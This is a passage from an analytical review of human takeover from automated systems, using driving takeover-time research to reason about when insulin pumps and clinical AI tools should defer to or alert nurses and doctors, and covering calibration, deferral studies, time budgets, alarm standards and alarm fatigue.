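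Drivers given five seconds to take over first braked deliberately after an average of 2.06 seconds and first steered deliberately after 2.27. For drivers given seven seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65. The five-second group did better on takeover time, but they braked more often and checked their mirrors less, and three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first, and the middle lane happened to be empty.

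Drivers who took over also handled the car much more roughly than those who had been driving all along. Their peak accelerations averaged 6.8 metres per second squared when they had five seconds to respond and 5.7 when they had seven, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 for the manual drivers. Drivers who took over with seven seconds were rougher than manual drivers with five, so the two extra seconds did not make up for not having been driving. The groups were small, with only five manual drivers left in the five-second condition after exclusions, and the difference between the two takeover groups was not statistically significant.

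*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports a later simulator experiment on which mental states are associated with the speed of a takeover and which with its quality. Fifty-seven drivers each took over nine times, with seven seconds available each time, in three densities of traffic and while doing a memory task of varying difficulty. The researchers used questionnaires and eye tracking to estimate situation awareness and spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeds the demands of the task. They then tested how much adding each measure improved predictions of takeover performance based only on driver characteristics such as age and experience.

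Drivers with better situation awareness had faster first reactions. Including situation awareness reduced the error in predicting when drivers looked at the road and when they pressed the takeover button by 9% to 10%, while including spare capacity made no significant difference to these predictions. Including spare capacity reduced the error in predicting takeover time itself by 12%, and including situation awareness reduced it by 6%. Drivers with less spare capacity also steered, braked and accelerated harder. Adding situation awareness did little to improve predictions of how smoothly they drove.

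An alert driver may therefore press the button at once and still take over badly if the situation is too demanding. But the experiment cannot establish that low spare capacity caused the rough driving. Drivers rated their own ability after each takeover, so a bad takeover could have lowered the rating. The researchers also treated long mirror checks as a sign of low spare capacity, but some drivers may just have been careful.

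*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed 6,206 takeovers during everyday driving in cars whose assistance systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It excluded takeovers in which the driver intended to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Drivers often took over without being asked, so the study measured time from the moment the system disengaged. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before that moment, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

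In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the one in front when the system disengaged. The researchers measured the danger by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Half the conflicts resolved within about 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter lasted longer than five seconds.

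Time to collision can keep falling after a driver correctly starts to brake, because the gap shrinks along with the closing speed. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, time to collision starts to rise only when the car decelerates, relative to the one in front, at more than *c*²/*s*. For example, if the gap is 30 metres and closes at 6 metres per second, the time to collision is 5 seconds, and the relative deceleration has to exceed 36/30, or 1.2 metres per second squared, before that time starts to rise.

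Drivers often take over because the gap is closing, so some of this danger would have developed anyway. Wang and Zhou cannot tell what would have happened if the system had stayed on. Their results do show that the first control input is too early to call a takeover successful. The same holds for the insulin pump, over a longer period, because blood sugar may keep rising for a while after the nurse correctly increases the dose.

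### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla on English motorways. In both settings, a recorded voice asked drivers to resume control, and they did so when they felt it was safe. The median time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator (longest 25.75) and 3.08 seconds on the road (longest 15.41).

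The Tesla drivers may have been faster for reasons other than being on a real road. They could take control by braking, steering or pushing a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra training and had used driver assistance before. Any of these differences could explain much of the 1.5-second gap between the medians.

Eriksson and colleagues also report strong correlations between simulator and road times, and conclude that simulators are good at showing the relative size and direction of effects. This conclusion goes further than their analysis allows, because they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before calculating the correlations. Any two lists sorted this way will correlate positively as long as the times vary. The result shows that the two distributions have similar shapes, but it cannot show that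 whatever slows drivers in a simulator also slows them on the road.

In another comparison in Liang and colleagues' review, 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. Again, the people may have differed as much as the setting. Google's professional test drivers, for example, averaged 0.84 seconds on public roads, but people whose job is to catch an automated car's mistakes are unlikely to be out of the loop. Drivers in real cars may well be faster than those in simulators, but neither comparison shows by how much.

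### From the driver's seat to the ward

The driving times themselves do not apply to nursing. A driver is already in the seat, with the controls within reach and most of the relevant information visible through the windscreen, but a nurse may be with another patient. In an invented example, a nurse takes 15 seconds to recognise which pump is sounding, 90 seconds to make the other patient safe, 30 seconds to reach the bed, and two minutes to read the history and check the line, for a total of 4 minutes and 15 seconds. A better alarm tone that saved one second would be a large improvement by driving standards but would hardly matter here, whereas a free colleague who could go straight to the bed would save a minute and a half.

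Deciding may also involve other people. A driver can brake without asking anyone, but in the hospital educator's example, the pump was already at the regime's limit, so a nurse might need a doctor's order to go higher. Until the order came, the nurse would control the pump but could not do what the patient needs. A useful measurement would record both when the nurse understood the problem and when someone with authority changed the treatment.

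An anaesthetist in an operating theatre is much more like a driver, with one patient and the controls nearby. Even there, people can miss things, such as the suction sounds in Tse and colleagues' trial. An alarm should be noticed more often because it is designed to attract attention, but being near the patient does not guarantee that people will notice it.

Several patterns seen in driving should also apply to clinicians, although the effect sizes will differ. Response times on a ward are probably skewed too, and perhaps more so, because a nurse in the middle of a procedure may be unable to leave. Having full hands should slow a nurse for the same reason that holding a device slows a driver. An audible alert should work better than a message on a screen nobody is looking at, though a ward has many competing alarms and staff may stop responding to them.

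Spare mental capacity may matter even more in hospitals than in cars. A nurse who knows the patient well could answer the alarm promptly but still manage the insulin badly if several other infusions need attention at the same time. This is a plausible inference from studies of drivers doing memory tasks, and it suggests that staffing could affect how well people take over as well as how quickly.

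The effect of urgency is harder to transfer from driving to medical devices. A driver who sees crashed cars ahead hurries, but a nurse cannot see high blood sugar, so the alarm has to convey how quickly the patient needs help. If it doesn't, the nurse may take as long as a driver with an empty road ahead, even when the patient has little time.

Practice helps drivers regain control faster, and it is likely to help clinicians too, but it also means the driving figures understate how long a first takeover takes. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many measurements come from drivers who had already taken over at least once that day. A nurse whose pump has worked without trouble for months is more like a driver taking over for the first time.

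Clinical takeover times therefore have to be measured in clinical settings. A hospital could start with its infusion pump logs, which can show when an alarm began and when someone changed the dose. It would need observers or simulations to time the steps in between, especially when the nurse arrived and when they understood the problem. The time a nurse takes to reach the bedside is useful for planning staffing, but, like the time a driver takes to put a hand on the wheel, it doesn't show when the person understood the situation.

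The hospital should report the slowest responses as well as the average, and separate night shifts from day shifts. It should also include alarms that nobody answered. Some will have stopped by themselves before anyone came, and leaving them out would make the nurses look faster than they were. Wang and Zhou had a similar problem when they lost track of the car in front before a conflict had ended. They used a standard statistical method that counts such a case as unresolved for as long as they could observe it. A hospital could similarly count an alarm that stopped after four unanswered minutes as a response that would have taken at least four minutes. The method assumes that nurses would have answered these alarms about as quickly as the others, which would be wrong if they had recognised the alarms as harmless and chosen not to come.

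## Deciding when to hand over

Even if a hospital has measured how long its nurses need to take over from a pump, the pump must still request the takeover early enough. If a takeover needs half an hour, the pump must predict at least half an hour ahead that it will lose control of the patient's blood sugar. Sujan and colleagues assume that it can, but they do not explain how. Several methods exist, and each misses failures that another might catch. Most of them perform worst when a model is wrong but reports high confidence.

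### Faults and limits in the device

A broken part is the easiest problem to detect, because the device can check for missing or impossible signals. FDA asks manufacturers to consider noise, delay and calibration drift too. Calibration drift, in which a sensor's readings slowly become less accurate, is harder to detect because a reading of 7.0 looks the same whether the patient's blood sugar is 7.0 or 5.5. A second sensor can reveal the error if it does not drift the same way. Some sensors also become less accurate when a person most needs to step in. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, can be less accurate when oxygen is low.

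A device can also reach the limit of what it can deliver. FDA's example is a delivery rate that has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without bringing the patient to the target. The device can detect this without knowing whether the patient is resistant to the drug or the line has come out. In the earlier example of internal bleeding, the dose reached its maximum ten minutes before the blood pressure alarm. The device could have given another 20 minutes' warning by extending a straight line through the doses up to minute 20, which would have predicted the maximum at minute 40.

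When blood sugar is falling, an insulin pump can stop the infusion but cannot give sugar, and the insulin already in the body keeps working. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider limits on the total amount of insulin delivered, including insulin to which the body has not yet responded. The pump also needs to account for this remaining insulin when determining whether to hand over, because a patient with a lot of it may need help even after the infusion stops.

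Neither check detects a treatment that is wrong but not extreme. For example, the pump that failed to detect that a septic patient needed tighter control could have had a perfect sensor and plenty of insulin in reserve.

### Forecasts

A forecast can give warning before the device reaches any limit. It may extend the recent trend or model how insulin, food and illness affect the patient. FDA lists many things that can disturb the response to treatment, including meals, other drugs, a change of position and the progress of the disease. A forecast can include one of these events only after it has happened, and only if the pump has data on it. In the case of the unrecorded steroid, the pump does not have that data.

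The pump can at least compare its past forecasts with what happened. If six readings in a row have come in well above the forecast, something the model leaves out is affecting the patient, and the pump could issue a request for that reason alone. But the errors have to build up before they stand out from ordinary variation, which shortens the warning the forecast was supposed to provide.

### Confidence as a signal

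A machine-learning model can attach a probability to its output, and a threshold on that probability can determine whether the system acts alone or defers to a person. Setting the threshold means weighing the harm of a missed emergency against the harm of an unnecessary call. Suppose that missing a dangerous drop in blood sugar is 50 times as bad as calling a nurse for nothing, and that a call always prevents the harm. The system should then call a nurse whenever the probability of a dangerous drop exceeds about 2%. But if the model gives a probability of 1% for a group of patients of whom 5% will have such a drop, the system won't call a nurse for any of them.

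The rule therefore needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a probability of 2% happen about 2% of the time. Tang and Chen point out in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) that people accept an overconfident model's errors with too little scrutiny, while an underconfident model escalates cases it could have handled. They trained a model to return a probability for every possible answer to questions about medical images, and compared it with a version that wrote its answers as text. The mismatch between probability and correctness shrank by a factor of 9 to 126 in three of four kinds of task, the exception being cell counting, with similar accuracy. The new model also received more detailed training, so the change of output may not account for all of the improvement.

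A system that uses its confidence to decide which cases to hand over must be less confident in the cases it gets wrong than in those it gets right. Calibration alone does not guarantee this. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no basis for choosing which patients to hand over.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a system called Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions. The system chose which tests to look at and then made a diagnosis, with a probability for each option at every step. Its confidence distinguished correct diagnoses from errors fairly well. It was right in 86.5% of admissions overall, and in 98.5% of those where it was most confident, which made up 49.3% of the total. Sending the other half to clinicians would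 have shown them about 94% of the errors, but only about a quarter of the cases they received would have contained one.

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for eight openly available models that interpret images. Each model saw single slices of brain scans, answered whether there was a tumour or gross abnormality, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for a confidence threshold above which at most 5% of the answers would be wrong. In patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no model had such a threshold, even though the researchers could choose it after seeing the right answers. When up to 10% of the answers could be wrong, one model could answer for 24.4% of the slices itself, and the others for at most 2.5%.

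The confidence scores depended mostly on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. For negative answers, it averaged 0.905 whether they were right or wrong. Rescaling these scores cannot help, because it leaves the cases in the same order. These were fairly small models that saw one slice at a time, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. Before a hospital relies on any model's confidence, it is still worth checking whether right answers have higher scores than wrong answers of the same kind.

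### Confidently wrong

Decision2Care's most confident diagnoses included four errors. Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single imaging report by removing or replacing results and rerunning the case, which was possible because a run took only about two seconds. A stricter threshold might have caught these cases, but it would probably also have sent clinicians many more correct diagnoses.

A system could run the same check before it acts and call a person whenever one report decides the outcome. But many correct diagnoses also depend on one kind of evidence. When Bao and colleagues left out the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that doctors measure to diagnose pancreatitis, accuracy in patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points. The check would therefore produce many calls about patients whose diagnosis was correct.

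A model may process a false reading exactly as it would a true one, so input errors are hard to catch from inside the model. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a small pilot in which AI agents used an image analysis tool that gave false findings. Agents at all four levels of ability did worse than they had without the tool, by 5.6 to 75 percentage points, although the loss was statistically significant only for the two weakest. An insulin pump with a drifting sensor has the same problem, and its designers would do better to test the sensor than to rely on the dosing model's confidence.

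Missing information can be just as misleading. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice medical questions in which an option to abstain replaced the right answer. The models stayed highly confident and failed to abstain. Exam questions are very different from patients, but the unrecorded steroid presents a similar problem because the true explanation is not among the options available to the pump.

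One response is to let the system request information before it requests a takeover. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats these as separate actions and tests language models on invented cases with incomplete evidence. Separating them revealed differences between models that were hidden when the only choices were to answer or abstain. On the ward, a nurse can say whether the patient has had any new drugs in much less time than a takeover requires, and the reply might allow the pump to carry on. But according to the paper, questions can also prolong the search for information without improving the decision, so a pump would have to count the wait for a reply against the time it has left.

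### Unfamiliar patients and equipment

A model that is reliable on patients like those in its training data may be unreliable on others. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) notes that accurate models can be poorly calibrated, especially when the data shift. The system it describes combines prescriptions from successive versions of its instructions and defers when those prescriptions do not agree closely enough. Disagreement is a sensible warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence that a prescription is right, since versions built from the same material may share a mistake.

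A safety check on the wrong population can mislead. In the brain scan study, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also tested their models on healthy volunteers, where every reported abnormality was an error. Without deferring a single slice, one model met a 5% error target and another met a 20% target. The second model looked safe in healthy people because it hardly ever reported a tumour. In glioma patients, it had found only 4.2% of the abnormal slices.

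Another approach, learning to defer, trains a system on examples of when people and the AI were right, so that it can send each case to whichever is likely to do better. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this approach with real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists 91.9%. Choosing between them for each case did not improve accuracy. When the system could also send a case to a radiologist along with the AI's advice, accuracy reached 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to people.

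That is a large gain, but Sun and colleagues had to treat the radiologists as a single hypothetical reader because different radiologists had read different images. The best version also did equally well when its only input was the name of the condition. It had learned which conditions to give to whom. This is useful for dividing up work, but it cannot identify an unusual patient with a common condition.

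*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods for deciding when to defer with five that estimate the model's uncertainty. The model's task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in 101,442 photographs of the eye. One learned method mostly deferred images of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise to the images, this method consistently deferred those it would have classified correctly and kept those it misclassified.

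The uncertainty methods generally performed better, but most were overconfident, and a tiny change in the threshold could make some of them defer everything. Wundram and Baumgartner then tested the models on photographs from a camera that was not used for the training data. None of the models classified these photographs acceptably, so there was no point in testing deferral.

A hospital can identify some unfamiliar inputs, such as images from a new camera, without an uncertainty estimate. FDA recommends entrance criteria, which are conditions that the patient and device must meet before automatic control begins. A list of approved sensors and patient groups could keep some unfamiliar inputs from reaching the model. It will not exclude a patient who meets every criterion but responds in a way the developers never saw.

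### What clinicians do when a system defers

Developers often estimate the benefit of deferral by assuming that people who receive a case will handle it as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or some combination. They judged three cases alone and then six with AI predictions. For one group, the system withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

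These results are for the decisions the AI got wrong, apart from a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to make the system less perfect.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed more needed treatments than when they worked alone. Before starting, they had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or may have paid more attention to the conditions that had a visible prediction. Missed treatments rose only slightly among clinicians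 who had used decision support before, but these clinicians also differed from the others in age and profession, so experience may not explain the smaller rise.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so this is close to a best case for detecting errors. A real system would miss some errors and defer more of the cases it had right. Anyone setting a deferral threshold should therefore use clinicians' accuracy just after they receive a deferral, which may be lower than their usual accuracy.

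### Time budgets in driving

These deferral studies say little about timing. An X-ray does not change while it waits for a radiologist, but a patient on an insulin infusion does, so the pump has to decide how early to issue its request as well as whether to issue one. Driving researchers have worked on this directly. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues express the time a car should give its driver as a sum:

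time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the part of the time budget beyond the expected takeover time. It allows for a wrong prediction and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre after first touching the brake or wheel. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds and a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds from ten experiments, so the buffer made up about two thirds of the budget.

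The mean buffer of 6.00 seconds is less certain than it looks. It is the average, across ten experiments, of the recommended time budget minus the takeover time. In eight of the ten, the experimenters recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Comparing four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but not whether nine would be better still. The experimenters recommended 15 seconds in one experiment, and excluding it would lower the mean buffer to 5.34 seconds.

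Liang and colleagues propose that a longer time budget improves outcomes only up to a point, so that a graph of outcome against time budget looks like an upside-down U. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, then level off and gradually decline. Safety stays high during the decline, but the takeover becomes inefficient, and drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it. The curve is a sketch based on the literature, and nobody has yet fitted it to data. Where it peaks will depend on the people and on what counts as a good outcome. In one experiment in the review, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

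A single fixed time budget for takeover cannot suit every situation. Experimenters commonly use seven seconds, which one study found too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. An adaptive system would predict how long the driver needs to take over in the current situation and add a buffer. The best-established inputs are the traffic, the car's own records, and sensors on the wheel and pedals. Measures of the driver's mental state, such as heart rate, are less reliable. On a ward, equivalent inputs might be the nurse's distance from the bed, the number of patients they have, and whether they are in the middle of a procedure.

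*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a simulator experiment to find the right buffer. The design was the same as in the experiment on situation awareness and spare capacity, again with 57 drivers and seven seconds for each takeover. Satisfaction, braking and steering were best with a buffer of five to six seconds, and the results for five and six seconds were almost the same. Drivers whose evasive manoeuvre took less than one second after they regained control tended to rush or overreact, so the researchers recommend leaving at least one second for it.

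Every driver had the same seven seconds, though, so those with a six-second buffer were the ones who took over in one second. They may have done well because they were better drivers or had an easier situation. The experiment also could not test whether a buffer of eight or ten seconds would help or harm.

After each takeover, the drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. Liang and colleagues used the answers to make a rule that sets the time budget by adding 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. The average gap between this budget and the one drivers wanted was 13% smaller than with a fixed seven-second budget. Some of the improvement must come from the budgets being longer, since drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, and the researchers did not compare the rule with a longer fixed budget. The rule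 also oddly gives a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds a total of 9.35 seconds, but a slightly slower driver at 3.1 only 8.40. None of the participants drove with an adaptive budget, so the rule still needs to be tested in use.

### Counting back from harm

FDA recommends that designers of fallback modes consider how long users need to respond in order to prevent a hazardous situation. For a clinical handover, the condition is:

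time until harm > time to reach a clinician + time to understand + time to act + time for treatment to take effect

The last term has no close equivalent in the driver's takeover time, because brakes work almost at once and the buffer covers the time a car takes to slow down. In medicine, the delay before an action takes effect may be longer than the clinician's own part of the takeover, so it is better to count it separately.

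In this example, a patient's glucose is falling towards the lower limit of 4.0 mmol/L even though the pump has stopped delivering insulin. All the times below are assumptions.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Reach a nurse and bring them to the bed | 12 minutes |
| Review the history and check the patient | 4 minutes |
| Give glucose | 3 minutes |
| Wait for the treatment to work | 10 minutes |
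| Total | 29 minutes |

If glucose falls by 0.05 mmol/L a minute, it will drop by 29 × 0.05 = 1.45 mmol/L in that time, so the request is due by the time glucose reaches 4.0 + 1.45 = 5.45 mmol/L. If glucose falls twice as fast, it will drop by 2.9 mmol/L, and the request is due by 6.9 mmol/L.

A fixed alarm at 5.45 would sound far too late for the second patient. Their glucose would reach 4.0 after 14.5 minutes, while the nurse was still reading the history, and would fall to 2.55 by the time the treatment worked. The same alarm would also sound for a patient who had been steady at 5.4 all night and needed nothing.

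Some nurses will take longer than expected, and the 29 minutes do not allow for this. Adding a ten-minute buffer raises the thresholds considerably, especially for the faster fall.

| Rate of fall | Request due with no buffer | Request due with a 10-minute buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 mmol/L a minute | 5.45 | 5.95 |
| 0.10 mmol/L a minute | 6.90 | 7.90 |

Sensor delay raises these thresholds further. If the reading is five minutes old and glucose is falling by 0.05 a minute, the true value is already 0.25 lower than the display. Without a buffer, the request is therefore due at a reading of 5.70. The calculation also assumes that glucose falls steadily, but a real fall may speed up or stop by itself.

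High blood sugar usually leaves more time to hand over. The hospital educator's patient was still at 25 after 15 minutes on the maximum dose, but would probably not come to harm in the next few minutes, so the pump could wait for better evidence that the insulin had failed. Waiting 15 minutes would use up half the time available to the patient with falling glucose.

In an anaesthetic emergency, there may be only a minute or two to prevent harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that an anaesthetised patient has stopped getting enough oxygen and will come to harm in 90 seconds. An anaesthetist beside the patient might need 5 seconds to respond, 20 to find the cause and 10 to correct it, and oxygen might take another 30 to recover, for a total of 65 seconds. That leaves 25 seconds to spare, or only 10 if the sensor takes 15 seconds to register the problem. If the anaesthetist is a minute away,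 any request made after the problem starts will be too late, and the patient depends on what the machine does in the meantime.

### The price of asking early

An earlier request gives the user more time to respond, but it relies on a longer forecast, which is less certain. Suppose errors in the pump's glucose forecasts follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3 mmol/L at 15 minutes ahead and 0.8 mmol/L at 45 minutes. The pump issues a request whenever it calculates at least a 10% chance that glucose will be below 4.0 mmol/L at the end of the forecast.

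At 15 minutes ahead, this means calling a nurse when the forecast is 4.38 or lower. At 45 minutes, the threshold rises to 5.03 because the possible error is much larger. Between two thirds and nine tenths of the patients whose 45-minute forecast falls between those two values would still be above 4.0 at the end of the 45 minutes without treatment. Calling a nurse for them is still correct, because the pump cannot yet distinguish them from the other patients, but most of the nurses who come will find nothing to treat.

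Needless requests take nurses away from other patients and make staff slower to respond to later requests. Early requests may also be hard to believe, even when they are justified. A nurse who finds an unremarkable glucose of 6.9 may reasonably go back to another patient unless it is obvious how fast the glucose is falling. There is no simple score for whether a system asks for help at the right times. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* could not count any deferral as clinically correct, because no validated standard exists for when deferral is appropriate.

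A two-stage request partly avoids this problem. The first signal warns that a takeover may be coming but requires no immediate action, and the second requests the takeover. The pump could send the first signal at 6.9, while the forecast is still doubtful, and cancel it if the fall slows. The nurse might use the time to finish with another patient and stay nearby. The gap between the signals matters. In a driving experiment cited by Liang and colleagues, people preferred a gap of seven seconds, and with nine seconds they paid more attention to their other task.

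The hospital can also shorten the forecast the pump needs by making the takeover quicker. If a nurse could reach the bed in 4 minutes instead of 12, the total in the glucose example would fall from 29 minutes to 21. When glucose is falling by 0.05 a minute, the pump could then wait until the level reached 5.05 instead of 5.45 before requesting a takeover, which would give it eight more minutes of readings.

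## Choosing the recipient and the message

Whether the pump gains those eight minutes depends on whom it alerts. The patient's nurse may be in the middle of a procedure with another patient while a colleague next door is free. The alert's content also affects how soon the person who responds can act.

### Whom to call

In intensive care, the patient's own nurse is usually the right recipient. Nurses there often spend a whole shift with one patient, and clinicians in Sujan and colleagues' 2019 interviews said that nurses feel responsible for that patient's treatment. Nurses also have information that the pump lacks. One nurse described checking the pumps while doing something else for the patient, as part of judging the patient's overall condition.

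Choosing whom to call is harder on a ward where each nurse has several patients. The person must first be able and authorized to give the treatment, since anyone else would have to call another person. Among those who qualify, the best one to call is whoever will understand the problem soonest, and that may not be the nearest person.

| Person | Finish current task | Reach the bed | Understand the problem | Total |
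|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's own nurse | 8 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Free colleague next door | 0 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Doctor two floors away | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

If the patient's glucose is falling and any nurse on the ward is allowed to give glucose, the pump should call the colleague. If glucose is high and the insulin is already at its limit, only the doctor can order more. It makes sense to call the doctor and the colleague at the same time, because the colleague can check the line in the meantime. If the line has come out, the doctor may not need to come.

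Authority to act also depends on technical access. FDA asks designers of fallback modes to consider whether users have access to the device programming they need. For example, a temporary nurse without a login could reach the bed first but be unable to change the dose.

Workload is the hardest thing for a system to judge. It could guess from a nurse's location or task list, but the nurse knows how busy they are. The *Guideline for Patient Monitoring and Medical Alarm Systems in hospitals* (2025), from the Dutch society for medical physics (NVKF), mentions an option for busy staff to refer their alarms to a colleague for a while. It strongly advises hospitals to define who handles alarms, and suggests one first responder with a "buddy" who can step in. It also strongly advises an alarm on the ward's phones if a room has no one assigned to it, which could easily happen when shifts change.

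The same guideline lists automatic escalation to a second person only as something hospitals may consider. That seems too weak for takeover requests, because the patient needs somebody to come. But escalation takes time. Suppose the pump waits three minutes for the first nurse to accept and another three for the buddy, then calls the nurse in charge, who takes six minutes to arrive. The total is 12 minutes, which is what the earlier glucose example allowed for bringing a nurse to the bed. With waits of five minutes each, the total would be 16. If glucose was falling by 0.05 mmol/L a minute, the pump would have to send its first request at 5.65 mmol/L instead of 5.45.

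Calling everyone at once avoids the waits, but it interrupts people who aren't needed, and each person called may assume that someone else will go. It is probably best kept for emergencies.

### Delivered, silenced, accepted

Escalation works only if the system can detect whether someone is responding. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) distinguished several easily confused events in its 2020 amendment to the international standard for medical alarms.

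| Event | What has happened | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed delivery | The alert has reached the nurse's device | Whether the nurse has noticed it |
| Acknowledged | Someone has silenced the sound | Whether anyone will deal with the problem |
| Responsibility accepted | Someone has agreed to deal with the problem | Whether they will get there in time |
| Responsibility rejected | Someone has declined | Who will go instead |
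| Responsibility undefined | Nobody has accepted or declined within the set time | Whether anyone knows about the problem |

"Acknowledged" is the most misleading of these terms. A nurse who silences the pump's alarm while walking past, meaning to come back later, has acknowledged it. Software that treated this as acceptance would stop calling other people. Under the standard, accepting responsibility may also silence the alarm, but accepting and silencing are separate functions.

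A nurse may accept from the corridor but then not reach the pump because another patient collapses. The standard requires a way to withdraw acceptance while the problem continues, but a nurse in the middle of a resuscitation is unlikely to have a hand free to do so. A designer could let the acceptance lapse if nobody logs in at the pump within a few minutes.

Some systems, such as one-way pagers, pass on information about alarms without guaranteeing that it arrives. The IEC requires these systems to carry a warning that staff should not rely on them to receive alarms. Systems that do confirm delivery must raise a separate alarm when the connection breaks. Designers should distinguish a broken connection from a nurse who doesn't answer, because the alert needs to go through another channel in the first case and to another person in the second.

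NVKF suggests that an alarm should ideally reach the phone within ten seconds. A ten-second delay is short compared with a walk of several minutes, but it would use up much of the 25 seconds that the anaesthetist in the earlier example had to spare.

IEC also recommends that systems log acceptances and rejections. A hospital could use the logged times to measure how long someone took to answer separately from how long they took to walk to the bed, which it cannot do with pump logs alone.

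### Sound, vibration and light

Yoon and colleagues' driving experiment, which found only a small advantage of sound over a visual signal, also tested vibration and combined signals. Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times, given here in seconds.

| Signal | On the phone | Watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
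| Vibration and sound | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Drivers responded about 0.3 seconds faster on average to pairs of signals than to single ones, and a third signal brought no further gain. Response times varied much more than this between drivers, with standard deviations of around one second in most conditions.

The stronger reason to combine signals in a hospital is that a nurse who misses one may notice the other. Saving 0.3 seconds would make no difference to a nurse who has to walk to the bed. Unlike a driver, who stays in the car, a nurse may be in another room, where they can't see a light on the pump and may not hear the pump either. A phone that vibrates and sounds stays with the nurse. The light is still useful once the nurse arrives, because the patient may have a dozen infusions running and the nurse has to find the right one.

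An alarm's sound can also indicate what the problem is. The IEC amendment introduces auditory icons, which imitate real sounds associated with the problem. A rattle of pills, for example, could stand for a fault in drug delivery. A second sound, the auditory pointer, attracts attention, conveys the alarm's priority and helps people locate the device. McNeer and colleagues reported in 2018 that people in a simulated clinical setting identified auditory icon alarms more accurately and quickly than the standard melodic alarms of the time. Manufacturers may also use spoken alarms if they validate them, for example in simulated clinical use. A spoken alarm can name the bed and the problem, but the patient and any visitors will also hear it.

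### Alarm fatigue

The choice of signal makes little difference if staff have stopped responding to alarms. The IEC defines alarm fatigue as a situation in which frequent alarms desensitise the people who should respond, so they may fail to notice an alarm, react late or do nothing.

Sujan and colleagues cite a 2015 review suggesting that one intensive care professional can be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. Over 12 hours, that is about one every 43 seconds, and spending ten seconds on each would take nearly three hours.

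Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors generated about 2.6 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

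These figures come from heart monitors, so they cannot be used to predict how often an insulin pump would issue unnecessary takeover requests. They do describe the conditions in which nurses would receive the pump's requests. A single request a day, even if it were always necessary, would add one more sound to nearly 200 others. A nurse who has learned that most alarms are false might respond to it late.

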